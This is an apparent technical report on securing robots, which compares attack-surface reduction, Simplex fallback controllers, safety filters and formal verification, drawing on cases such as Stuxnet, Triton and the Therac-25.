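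Some of the tools decide what to keep by running the program on a set of tests and recording which code it uses. These tools deleted up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often removed error handling, because tests rarely trigger errors, and sometimes removed the code that stops parallel tasks from interfering with one another. Bilal and colleagues warn that such cuts can create new vulnerabilities. A robot's code for handling a failed sensor would be at similar risk, since a short test on a healthy robot would never use it. Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by dividing software into modules from the start, so that a program includes only the modules it needs. *Enhancing Security through Modularization* (Abdollahpour, Dietrich and Lam, 2024) concludes that more modular libraries can lead to more secure software.

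Size is a poor guide to how secure a single program is. Yarbo's shared root password gave access to thousands of mowers, and counting lines or branches would not have revealed it. In Firefox, nearly all the files that the model flagged as risky had no known vulnerability, though some may have had undiscovered ones. A long file that many people have tested can be safer than a short one that only its author has read.

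### A narrower claim

The evidence supports the claim that a robot is harder to hack when less of its code is exposed to outsiders or able to control the motors, provided that the necessary checks remain. It doesn't support the general claim that simpler systems are harder to hack. The studies measured browsers, web applications and operating systems, so applying their findings to robots takes some inference.

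On the G1, the narrower claim would support removing the chatbot or isolating it from the motors. It would also support adding authentication to the robot's network bridge, even though authentication needs more code. A robot with a million lines of vision software that can't command the motors directly could be safer than one with 100,000 lines of software that can all command them, as long as the isolation holds and something limits what the motors do when the vision software is wrong.

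A small component still needs checking, because even 10,000 lines of motor-control code would probably contain a few faults, and one could be enough for an attacker. But engineers have time to read all of the code in a component that small.

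## What can be removed or disconnected, and what is lost?

Owners and manufacturers can expose less of a robot's code to outsiders by removing functions or connections, but the robot then loses what they allowed it to do. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that a country should accept such losses in the systems its security depends on. The title refers to his view that digital technology both helps and endangers its users. For example, the connections that let people work together also let intruders in.

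In the report summary reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, Danzig recommends stripping systems down so that they do less but have fewer vulnerabilities, and giving people and non-digital equipment a part in running them. In a later lecture, he asked why office printers have memory when most people only print with them, according to NYU Polytechnic School of Engineering's *Richard Danzig of the Rand Corp. Delivers the Fifth Sloan Foundation Lecture*. He didn't want to impose this simplification on every device, and advised the government not to regulate systems that aren't critical.

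The chemical industry developed a similar principle decades earlier. After an explosion in 1974 at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, the engineer Trevor Kletz gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the lecture as the first clear account of inherently safer design, which means avoiding a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. Engineers can use a safer material, keep less of the dangerous one, handle it under milder conditions or simplify the plant.

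The chemical that leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984 was an intermediate product that the plant stored for convenience. If the plant had used it up as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, according to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*. Similarly, nobody can record conversations through a robot that has no microphone. But removing one hazard can increase another. Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* gives the example of a plant that keeps less of a chemical but has to process it at a higher pressure.

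Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, combines the two ideas in cyber-informed engineering, whose 12 principles include design simplification and planned resilience (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). Engineers first identify the functions that must not fail, then change the physical design so that a digital attack can't cause the worst outcomes. Steffenson writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that the goal is to limit the consequences of any attack, however sophisticated, and not to disconnect everything. Under this approach, a robot could keep its internet connection if its motors were too weak to injure anyone.

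### Switching off unused services

The mildest measure is to switch off services the owner doesn't use. Attackers can exploit the flaw in Universal Robots' arms only if the owner has turned on a particular network service, so an owner who doesn't need that service loses nothing by leaving it off. Turning off Bluetooth after set-up would have blocked the wireless attacks on Unitree's robots, though it would have been somewhat inconvenient whenever the Wi-Fi password changed.

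This leaves every other service open. Disabled software also remains on the robot, so an intruder with root access can turn it back on. An update might also do this, just as Yarbo's updates restored the root password that owners had changed.

Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to disable Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks, but told IEEE Spectrum that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

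### A separate network

Putting robots on their own network stops an infected office computer from reaching them, and stops a hacked hospital robot from attacking the computers that hold patient records. It doesn't protect a robot from other devices on the same network. The Vision 60's control page, for example, was open to anyone who had joined the robot's own Wi-Fi. If a warehouse puts all its robots on one separate network, a worm can still spread among them.

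Disconnecting a robot from the network cuts its links to other systems. A delivery robot that can't reach the hospital's network can't call a lift or find out that a ward has closed. The owner can allow a few exceptions, such as messages to the lift, but each one adds to the attack surface.

### Local operation without a cloud

A robot can also work without the manufacturer's servers, taking its commands from a phone or computer in the same building. Nobody can then take over a whole fleet through a shared server, as researchers could with DJI's and Shark's vacuums. The robot also keeps working if the company closes its servers. Storing data on the robot doesn't protect it if the robot stays connected to the cloud, as the exposure of the DJI Romo's floor plans showed.

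Disconnecting a robot from the cloud does not fix flaws in its own software. The Hookii mower, for example, gave root access to anyone on its local network. The owner also can no longer control the robot or watch its video from elsewhere, and loses any function that needs more computing power than the robot has. A company could buy its own server to run those functions, but it would then have to secure the server, and a small company may do this worse than the manufacturer.

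### One-way data links

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data out of a system but not in. One common design has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no path back. A designer could put such a link between the computer that controls the motors and the one with the radio. The owner would still receive battery levels and joint readings, but no message from the radio could reach the motors, whatever flaws the software had.

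If the link only carried data out to the radio computer, the owner couldn't send commands either, so this design suits a robot with a fixed job, such as inspecting the same corridor every night. An intruder who took over the radio computer could still spy on the outgoing data or falsify what the owner sees. Reversing the link so that it only carried data in would keep the robot's data private but leave the motors open to attack.

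The sender on a one-way link also can't tell whether a message has arrived. If 1% of messages go missing at random, sending each one twice reduces the loss to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if interference blocks the link for a full second, both copies may be lost.

### No radio at all

A robot without a radio receives commands through buttons, a cable or a plugged-in memory device. Removing the radio blocks the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi attacks described earlier, as well as any worm that spreads wirelessly. A fixed factory arm loses little because it already has a power cable, but a mobile robot can lose a lot.

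In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so many drones now trail a thin glass fibre that carries video and commands as light instead of a radio link. A jammer can't block the fibre, and an intruder would need access to it or to the equipment at either end to send false commands. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

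The fibre limits how far a drone can fly. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* gives a range of more than 30 kilometres, and about 40 for one Ukrainian model. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) puts the longest cables on record at 50 kilometres. The fibre canister can weigh up to 5 kg, which leaves less capacity for explosives (Roche, *A Revolution in Drone Warfare*, 2026). El HuffPost's *Los expertos militares ucranianos coinciden* reports that Russian drones with 40-kilometre spools are slower and in some cases can carry only light loads.

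Sources disagree about how much the fibre restricts movement. A Ukrainian engineer told Roche that it tangles in undergrowth and that a passing car or animal can break it. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), written for the US Army, says that fast drones can unwind the fibre without tangling it, even in forests. Both could be right. Braszko also warns that circling an object can snag or break the fibre, and a drone searching among trees will turn more often than one flying straight through. Several fibres leading back to one place can also reveal where the operators are.

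The price of fibre rose from about $4 per kilometre in spring 2026 to nearly $30 in November, according to UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material*. That raised the cost of 30 kilometres from about $120 to about $900, and a drone can't reel the fibre back in for another flight. Analysts expect drone makers to buy 146 million kilometres in 2026, enough for nearly 5 million flights using 30 kilometres each.

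A Starlink satellite terminal costs only around $300, according to Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*. Report.az's *Data centers and drones drive sharp rise in fiber-optic prices* (2026) says some Ukrainian manufacturers are switching from fiber to Starlink, which means going back to radio and depending on another company's network.

Few civilian robots could use a trailing fibre. A hundred warehouse carts would soon tangle their fibres, and a robot mower might cut the one it trails. A cable is more practical for a robot that inspects a pipe and leaves the way it came in.

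### Malware without a network

Removing every network connection doesn't keep all malware out. The control computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. Once inside, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

An offline robot is open to the same kind of attack, because its updates and repairs arrive on USB drives or a technician's laptop. If the laptop is infected and the technician visits 40 robots in a month, the malware can reach all 40. Offline robots still need to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. That check wouldn't protect against a part that someone tampered with before delivery. Danzig's slides for a 2015 talk mention that, before Stuxnet, someone had corrupted frequency converters that Iran bought.

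Isolation still makes an attack harder. The attackers needed someone to carry the worm inside, and they couldn't watch the results and correct their mistakes as they could have over an open connection. A criminal who wants thousands of easy victims would probably choose connected robots, but a government with a specific target may accept the extra work.

Since malware can cross an air gap, a dangerous machine also needs protection that works after an infection. Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory suggests an analogue vibration sensor that triggers a protective mechanism when machinery receives destructive instructions, according to IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*. The sensor reacts to the shaking itself, so malware can't hide the danger by falsifying numbers on a screen, as long as the sensor's signal doesn't pass through the infected computer.

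### Physical limits

Physical limits are the most drastic simplification because no software can restore the lost capability. Suppose a robot arm can push with a force of at most F. If its hand starts from rest and moves a distance d, the motors can give it at most

E = F × d

of energy. An arm that lifts 5 kg needs a force of at least 49 newtons. If it can push sideways just as hard, then over half a metre it can deliver about 25 joules. An arm that lifts only 0.5 kg needs a tenth of the force and can deliver a tenth of the energy. An intruder can't exceed these limits by changing the software, but the owner of the weaker arm can't use it to lift a 5 kg box. The formula leaves out the weight of the arm itself, which adds energy when it swings down. It also says nothing about crushing, where a slow but strong grip can injure someone.

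A designer could try to avoid the trade-off by using a spring to support 4.5 kg of the load, leaving only 0.5 kg to the motors, but this would move most of the danger from the motors to the spring. If an intruder opened the gripper and dropped the load, the spring would push the empty arm upwards with about 44 newtons and deliver up to 22 joules over the same half metre.

Speed limits can be physical too. A centrifugal brake has weights that move outwards as a wheel spins faster and press against a drum once it reaches a certain speed. Unlike the software speed limit on the Create 3 base, it can't be changed over a network, but a user who wants more speed would have to adjust it by hand. A mechanical stop, such as a steel block that prevents a joint from turning too far, can't be changed over a network either. It could keep an arm away from a walkway even if someone had tampered with the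 arm's calibration files. But neither device prevents a harmful movement within the permitted range, such as the museum robot's kick.

Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* describes a proposal to require mechanical safeguards of this kind in critical infrastructure. The proposal also calls for federal subsidies for separate networks and hardware-enforced isolation, because resilient systems cost more to build and run.

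The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, shows what can happen when software replaces such safeguards. It treated them with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. The Therac-25's designers removed many of these and relied almost entirely on software for safety, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains.

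The Therac-25's software had several flaws. One could leave the machine set to fire the strong beam with no target if an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. The earlier Therac-20 had the same software flaws, but its interlocks prevented overdoses. Because the interlocks didn't depend on the software, they would also have helped against an intruder.

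The manufacturer's repair plan included a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit added a component to the machine, but patients' safety no longer depended on software alone.

In *The Therac-25*, an article published three decades after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in modern machines. A robot's red stop button may be one of these backups. In a hard-wired emergency stop, the button opens the circuit that powers the motors, and no program can close it again. If the button only sends a message to the main computer, an intruder may be able to cancel the stop. Makris says this is possible on Yarbo's mowers. A tester can check for this weakness by pressing the button and then trying to restart the motors from the software.

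### The case for staying connected

A disconnected robot can't download security updates. The UniPwn flaw, for example, was in the robots' own software, so a robot that went offline but kept its Bluetooth on would have remained vulnerable until someone updated it by hand. Some of the fastest repairs in 2026 were made on manufacturers' servers, but this is a weak argument for the cloud, because many of the flaws were in the cloud services themselves.

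The risk from a published flaw is roughly the number of days until the owner installs a fix, multiplied by the daily chance of an attack. Suppose a connected robot gets the fix in 2 days, while a technician updates an offline one every 90 days. The offline robot waits 45 days on average, or 22.5 times as long, so it is safer only if disconnecting it makes an attack more than 22.5 times less likely on any given day. This may well be true of a robot in a locked building, but probably not of one in a shopping centre with its Bluetooth on. The comparison leaves out flaws that only attackers know about. No update can fix those yet, so they are a reason to disconnect.

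AI makes both problems worse because it can find flaws faster in connected and offline robots. Steffenson points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and concludes that critical functions shouldn't depend on defenders always fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. He therefore wants to limit what attackers can reach and keep defending whatever remains reachable.

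A disconnected robot also can't receive a remote stop command. If a company discovers that a software fault makes its 500 delivery robots ignore red lights, it could stop the connected ones within minutes but would have to send people to find the others. *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of 'cutting-edge' weapons*, an opinion piece, likewise argues that uncrewed aircraft that lose contact just as the pilot in command has to change plans will carry on with a mission that no longer makes sense.

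A very limited connection might preserve the remote stop. The robot could listen for an authenticated "continue" message every second and stop if none arrived. Someone who jammed the signal could halt the robot but not steer it, and poor reception would also halt it. These stops would be tolerable for a cart but dangerous for a drone in flight.

The third loss is shared learning. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours of use. One robot working 10 hours a day would take about 27 years on average to show it. A fleet of 10,000 would show it about once a day, and a manufacturer that received their reports could warn every owner. Danzig proposed that companies pool reports of cyberattacks, as aviation does with reports of near misses. Owners could save a robot's records and send them in later, so a permanent connection isn't essential. But they would mostly do so after visible accidents,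 and the manufacturer would hear little about near misses.

### Fewer connections can mean more software

A robot without a link to its operator has to make more decisions itself. A warehouse cart that takes its route from a central computer can run fairly simple software. Without that link, it needs its own map, a way to recognise obstacles and rules for giving way to other carts. Removing the connection blocks remote attacks, but the extra software has its own bugs, and an attacker might trigger some of them through the cart's cameras.

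Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia are making this exchange to cope with jamming. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the "target lock" on many Ukrainian drones. A person chooses the target, and the software keeps steering towards it if the link fails during the last seconds of flight. Russian Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals, according to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade and the company TENCORE have tested an AI navigation system on a ground robot in combat.

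Each of these systems relies on software instead of a signal that an enemy can jam, but the software can make mistakes. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres by itself. If its software makes an error on the way, the drone could threaten friendly forces or civilians, and without a link the operator couldn't call it back.

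## Can a simple controller keep a complex robot safe?

A robot that makes more of its own decisions needs more software than anyone can check completely. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use such software without trusting it, because a simple fallback controller can take over from the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this architecture for robots that run on neural networks, since testing before release can't cover everything a robot will encounter. Engineers then only have to limit what the network can do when it is wrong, instead of proving it correct.

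### How the switch decides

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a much faster program that is too complicated to prove correct. The system runs the fast program first, isolated so that it can rearrange the list but not add, delete or change an item. A small verified component then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the result is always correct and a faulty fast program can only waste time.

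Motor commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether a step to the left is the correct move. Simplex makes an easier check: whether the fallback controller could still bring the robot to safety after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. If there is any doubt, the fallback takes over. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version for drones in which both controllers receive the sensor readings and calculate a command in every cycle, so the fallback never has to start up in an emergency. A decision module chooses which command reaches the motors.

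The states from which the fallback can still succeed form the recoverable region, which control engineers often call the region of attraction. Take a cart that is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, with a fallback controller that only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is

v² / (2a) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

The switch can't wait until the wall is 1 metre away, though, because the complex controller still drives the cart between checks. Suppose the switch checks the cart ten times per second and the cart can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In the tenth of a second between checks, the cart could reach 2.2 metres per second and get 0.21 metres closer to the wall. It would then need another 1.21 metres to stop, so the switch has to act when the wall is still 1.42 metres away. This margin doesn't depend on why the complex controller misbehaves,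 so in principle it covers malware as well as bugs.

For some machines, engineers can calculate the region from the equations of motion. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a pendulum that a neural network had to keep upright. They also tested a small rover with a camera and a lidar. Equations for everything the rover might meet would have been too hard to write, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead. In both cases the fallback handled the neural network's mistakes.

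A fallback can itself be a capable controller. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The controller can also be very basic. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided because the vision system could misjudge their positions. Crenshaw's redesigned system also reports how certain each car's position is, and a car stops when its position is uncertain. In trials, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

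### Why a simple backup beats a vote

An older way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program and take a vote among the versions' outputs. Sha argues that a simple fallback is a better use of the money. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, lists the three postulates the argument starts from: more complex software is harder to make reliable, all else being equal; the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first; and every project has a limited budget.

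Let R be the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, then R = exp(−λt). The rate should rise with the program's complexity C and fall with the effort E that goes into it. The simplest rule of this kind is λ = kC/E, where k is a constant, which gives

R = exp(−kCt/E)

This also fits the postulate about the last few bugs. With k = t = 1 and C = 10, raising the effort from 10 to 20 increases R from 0.37 to 0.61, but raising it again to 30 increases R only to 0.72.

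Now suppose that the budget is fixed at 10 units of effort. A team that spends all of it on one controller with a complexity of 10 gets

R = exp(−10/10) ≈ 0.37

If three teams share the effort, each version gets a third of it and has a reliability of exp(−3), or about 0.05. The vote comes out right if at least two of the three versions work, which has a probability of

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) ≈ 0.007

Voting makes things much worse here, because it helps only when most versions are usually right.

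The team could instead spend half its effort on a fallback controller with a complexity of 1. The fallback's reliability is then

R = exp(−1/5) ≈ 0.82

and if the switch and the isolation are perfect, the robot is at least that likely to stay safe. The complex controller gets the other half, and its reliability drops from 0.37 to exp(−2), about 0.14. The robot is much safer but will need its fallback more often, so it may get less work done.

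These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the postulates would allow other formulas. Tröger (2014), in *Software Dependability*, reports that a single version is still more reliable than a vote among several if the failure rate falls with the square of the effort, or with its square root. But he also notes that extra versions may take much less than a full share of the effort, which would favor voting.

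However, the voting formula assumes that the versions fail independently. Tröger describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. A million tests revealed faults, about half of which occurred in more than one version. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that neural networks can similarly share faults, so a second network is a poor backup for the first. A fallback that works by a different method or uses a different kind of sensor is less likely to repeat the mistake.

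The model also covers only chance failures. Its figure of 0.82 applies when nobody is attacking the fallback, but someone who can rewrite the fallback can make it fail.

### What an attacker changes

Sha requires that faults in a Simplex design's complex software cannot corrupt the fallback, and that the fallback runs on time and works correctly despite the other faults its designers planned for. An attacker can try to break each of these conditions.

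In early Simplex designs, both controllers and the switch were ordinary programs on the same computer. An intruder with root access to such a robot could replace all three. The intruder might also defeat the protection without changing the fallback controller, by keeping the computer too busy to run the switch on time. If the cart's next check came after half a second instead of a tenth, the cart could be moving at 3 metres per second by then. It would need 3.5 metres to stop, including the distance covered before the check, so the margin of 1.42 metres would be too short.

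The fallback also needs accurate sensor data. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how sound or electromagnetic interference can disturb the motion sensors that keep a drone level and make it crash immediately. A fallback that relied on the same sensors would crash the drone too. Their recovery system works out the drone's tilt from other measurements, including its position, velocity and rotor speeds. This helps as long as the attacker can't falsify those as well.

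Even with good data, a switch protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) uses Stuxnet as its example. In one case, the worm drove a motor that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz to 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604. A switch that didn't check the frequency would have let those commands through. Likewise, a switch that protected only a humanoid's balance would have allowed the museum robot's kick.

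Attackers have reached a real safety controller. Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which shut the process down if it becomes dangerous and otherwise do nothing, as Purdue University's *The Triton Malware Attack* explains. In August 2017, malware called Triton attacked the controllers of such a system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The course material in OT Security Notes (2026) calls it the first known malware designed to attack safety systems.

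The attackers got in through the engineering workstation for the safety controllers. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the refinery offline while the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens, according to an E&E News report reprinted in knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃*. Purdue University credits another safety system, which detected that the controllers' code had changed.

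E&E News describes the shutdown as a last effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes the security company FireEye, which concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were still developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by mistake. Either way, they had reached the equipment meant to limit the damage if everything else failed. The safety controller was separate, but the attackers could reach a computer that was able to reprogram it. A robot would have the same weakness if its update service could rewrite the fallback.

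### Versions built to resist attack

Mohan and colleagues designed the Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A, for machines that malware has already infected. Its fallback controller and switch run on a separate chip connected to the sensors and motor. The main computer can therefore only propose commands, even if an intruder has root access to it.

The chip also measures how long the main computer takes to run its control program. Simple control software takes almost the same time in every cycle, so a change suggests that something else is running. Mohan and colleagues tested this on a motorised cart that balanced a rod upright. The program's normal running times mostly fell within a 0.6-microsecond range. To imitate malware, the team added a short loop of extra calculations, which the chip could detect within 5.7 microseconds. A switch that monitored only the rod and the cart took 100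 milliseconds, about 17,500 times as long, to detect an intruder trying to topple the rod.

The added loop was a crude substitute for malware. An intruder who changed a single number, such as the gain of a joint, would probably not change the running time. The switch would still monitor the machine's movements, but the 2-millimetre error that Quarta and colleagues produced in a factory arm would never bring the arm near an unsafe state. S3A is designed to prevent a crash and would do little to stop sabotage of the arm's work.

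S3A also assumes that engineers rarely update the machine and never do it remotely, which isn't true of most of the robots in this report. A manufacturer could keep remote updates for the complex controller and put the fallback on a chip that nobody can rewrite. But then a mistake in the fallback would remain until someone replaced the chip.

Other designs run everything on one processor and use software to divide it into separate environments. University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone with two environments, a normal one for most of its software and a secure one for the few programs it needs to stay under control. *VirtualDrone* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents the underlying framework, which gives the drone virtual sensors, actuators and communication links. The drone could keep flying after a cyberattack shut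 down its flight controller, and it returned home when it detected a suspicious change to its flight plan. The whole design depends on the barrier between the two environments, which neither attack targeted. The next section looks at whether engineers can prove that such a barrier is secure.

Nesti and colleagues used a similar barrier. Their neural network runs under Linux on one side, and the sensors, motors and fallback controller are on the other. The software that maintains the barrier can also shut down an infected side and restore a clean copy, although the experiments did not cover this feature.

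*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of ways to make such machines resilient, describes two more defences. BFT++ passes each input to the backup controller slightly later than to the main one, so if a malicious input crashes the main controller, the system can detect the crash before the backup processes the same input. YOLO restarts the controller as often as every 100 milliseconds to clear malware from its memory. But restarting doesn't repair the flaw that let the malware in, so an attacker who is still connected can try again after each restart.

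Giving each part of a robot its own fallback isn't enough either, because the parts affect one another, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out. Suppose a robot's arm freezes while holding a heavy box out in front, and its wheels brake hard at the same moment. Each reaction is sensible by itself, but together they could tip the robot over.

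### Filters that correct each command

A safety filter intervenes more gently than Simplex. It sits between the planner and the motors, and when a command would break a safety limit, it substitutes the closest command that wouldn't. Let φ be the distance that a robot has to keep from an obstacle minus its actual distance. Then φ is negative while the robot is far enough away and positive when it is too close. A common type of filter, the control barrier function, requires that

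φ′ ≤ −λφ

where φ′ is the rate at which φ changes and λ is a positive number that the designer chooses (it has nothing to do with the failure rate in Sha's model). In words, the less room the robot has left, the more slowly it may approach, and if it is already too close, it must back away.

Suppose the robot's hand has to stay at least 20 centimetres from a person and λ is 2 per second. At 70 centimetres, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 30 centimetres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, so if the planner outputs 0.6, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2. At 10 centimetres, the hand has to retreat at 0.2 metres per second or faster.

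In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues showed in *Not an Accident* that ordinary-looking requests could defeat all seven filters they tested. The attacker has no special access to the robot and asks only for things that any user may request. The robot can carry out each request safely when it is the only task, but an extra errand in the middle of another task can leave its arm in a position or at a speed that the filter can't handle when the original task resumes. Every filter failed in simulation, and the team then reproduced one chosen case for each on a Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle.

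Authentication wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because the requests came from a legitimate user. The sensor data was accurate, and the filters ran as designed.

One cause is that a filter's settings suit some situations and not others. As a simplified example, suppose that a hand is 5 centimetres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. To stop in time, it has to slow down at

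v² / (2d) = 1² / (2 × 0.05) = 10 metres per second squared

If the filter's setting requires only 5, the hand will hit the obstacle even though the filter corrects it all the way. If the setting requires 10 but the joints can manage only 8, no command satisfies the filter. At half the speed, the hand would need only 2.5, so the setting of 5 would be enough. Bao and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they raised the setting in one of their simulated cases. The attack stopped working at first, but it worked again at higher values because the arm could no longer move away as fast as the filter required.

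The filters also look only one step ahead, avoiding the immediate danger without checking whether the robot will still have a safe move afterwards. A filter might move an elbow away from a wall and towards a cupboard until there is no room on either side. A Simplex switch with a correct recoverable region would avoid this, because the region includes only states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe. But that region is very hard to calculate for a humanoid with many joints. Nesti and colleagues note that methods that calculate all the states a machine could reach need a lot of computing power and scale badly to complex machines.

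The study shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. The attacker has to know the filter, its settings, the task and the positions of the obstacles. For the first set of simulations, the team also chose where to put the obstacle. Bao and colleagues write that an adversary can always steer a robot into a state its filter can't handle, as long as filters account only for the present. That claim is too strong, since they also say that many situations allow no successful attack.

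A robot could refuse new requests until it has finished its current tasks, which would make these attacks much harder. But then a nurse couldn't give a hospital robot an extra errand along its way. Another option is a monitor that halts the robot on contact, but an abrupt stop could make a humanoid fall. Filters that plan further ahead and guarantee that the robot always has a safe action available are still a research problem.

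### The cost of caution

Designers have to set the switch for the worst conditions they expect. Suppose the cart's floor is sometimes wet, and the fallback can then brake at only 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the switch has to act 2.63 metres from the wall instead of 1.42. To keep the old distance, the cart would have to slow to about 1.4 metres per second. It would then run 30% slower all the time, even though the floor is usually dry.

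*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to recover some of this loss for mobile robots. The system recalculates the region for current conditions as the robot runs, and can choose among several fallback controllers. It kept the robot safe when the team deliberately introduced faults. The cart could use the same method to drive faster on dry days. But if it relied on a sensor or a shared map for the floor's condition, an attacker could falsify that data to make a wet floor appear dry, and the switch would act too late.

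False alarms also waste time. If a switch checks the robot 50 times per second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will interrupt the work about every five and a half hours. In the S3A experiments, the control program occasionally took much longer than usual because other devices were using the same data connection. The monitor could mistake such a delay for an intrusion. Mohan and colleagues argue that more predictable hardware would avoid most of these delays, but it may not suit a robot that must also run a large neural network.

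After a false alarm, the robot has to return to its complex controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may keep taking over from each other, which can make the robot unstable. Designers can require the robot to be well inside the safe region before it switches back. They can also try to prevent unnecessary switches. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, an earlier variant called Neural Simplex tries to do this by letting the fallback pass some information to the complex controller. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to the software that interprets sensor data.

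A robot can also stay safe at every moment and still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. Without such a check, a delivery robot might detour safely around every pedestrian and run out of battery in the street.

### Forcing the fallback

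An attacker who can't defeat the fallback may be able to trigger it. Bonaci and colleagues repeatedly set off the Raven surgical robot's emergency stop. If FireEye was right about Triton, the refinery's attackers triggered the fallback there by accident. The more readily a system switches to its fallback, the easier this becomes. An intruder on a machine with S3A would only have to run a small extra program to make the chip take control away from the main computer. Someone who could make suspicious changes to the ARSimplex drone's flight plan could send it home whenever they liked.

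For a warehouse cart, stopping is much better than a collision. But if one message can trip the switches of 500 carts, the attacker can stop the whole warehouse and demand a ransom without getting past a fallback.

The designer also has to decide who may end the fallback. If the robot returns to its complex controller by itself, malware in that controller can interfere again each time. If a technician must inspect the robot first, an attacker who triggers the fallback once across the fleet leaves the owner with 500 carts to inspect.

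A more capable fallback could keep a cart moving at 0.5 metres per second instead of stopping it. At a quarter of its normal speed, the cart would have a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. It would still make deliveries, so the attacker would gain much less. But the fallback would have to navigate the warehouse and avoid people, which takes far more code than applying the brakes, and engineers would have to check all of it.

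## Can the critical software be proved secure?

When a fallback controller or an isolating barrier is small enough, engineers can formally verify it as well as read and test it. They write a mathematical proof that it meets its specification and have a computer check every step.

### What a proof establishes

Suppose a robot has a small program that limits its speed. The program passes on a requested speed if it is between −1 and 1 metre per second, and otherwise outputs the nearer limit. The specification is that the output never lies outside those limits.

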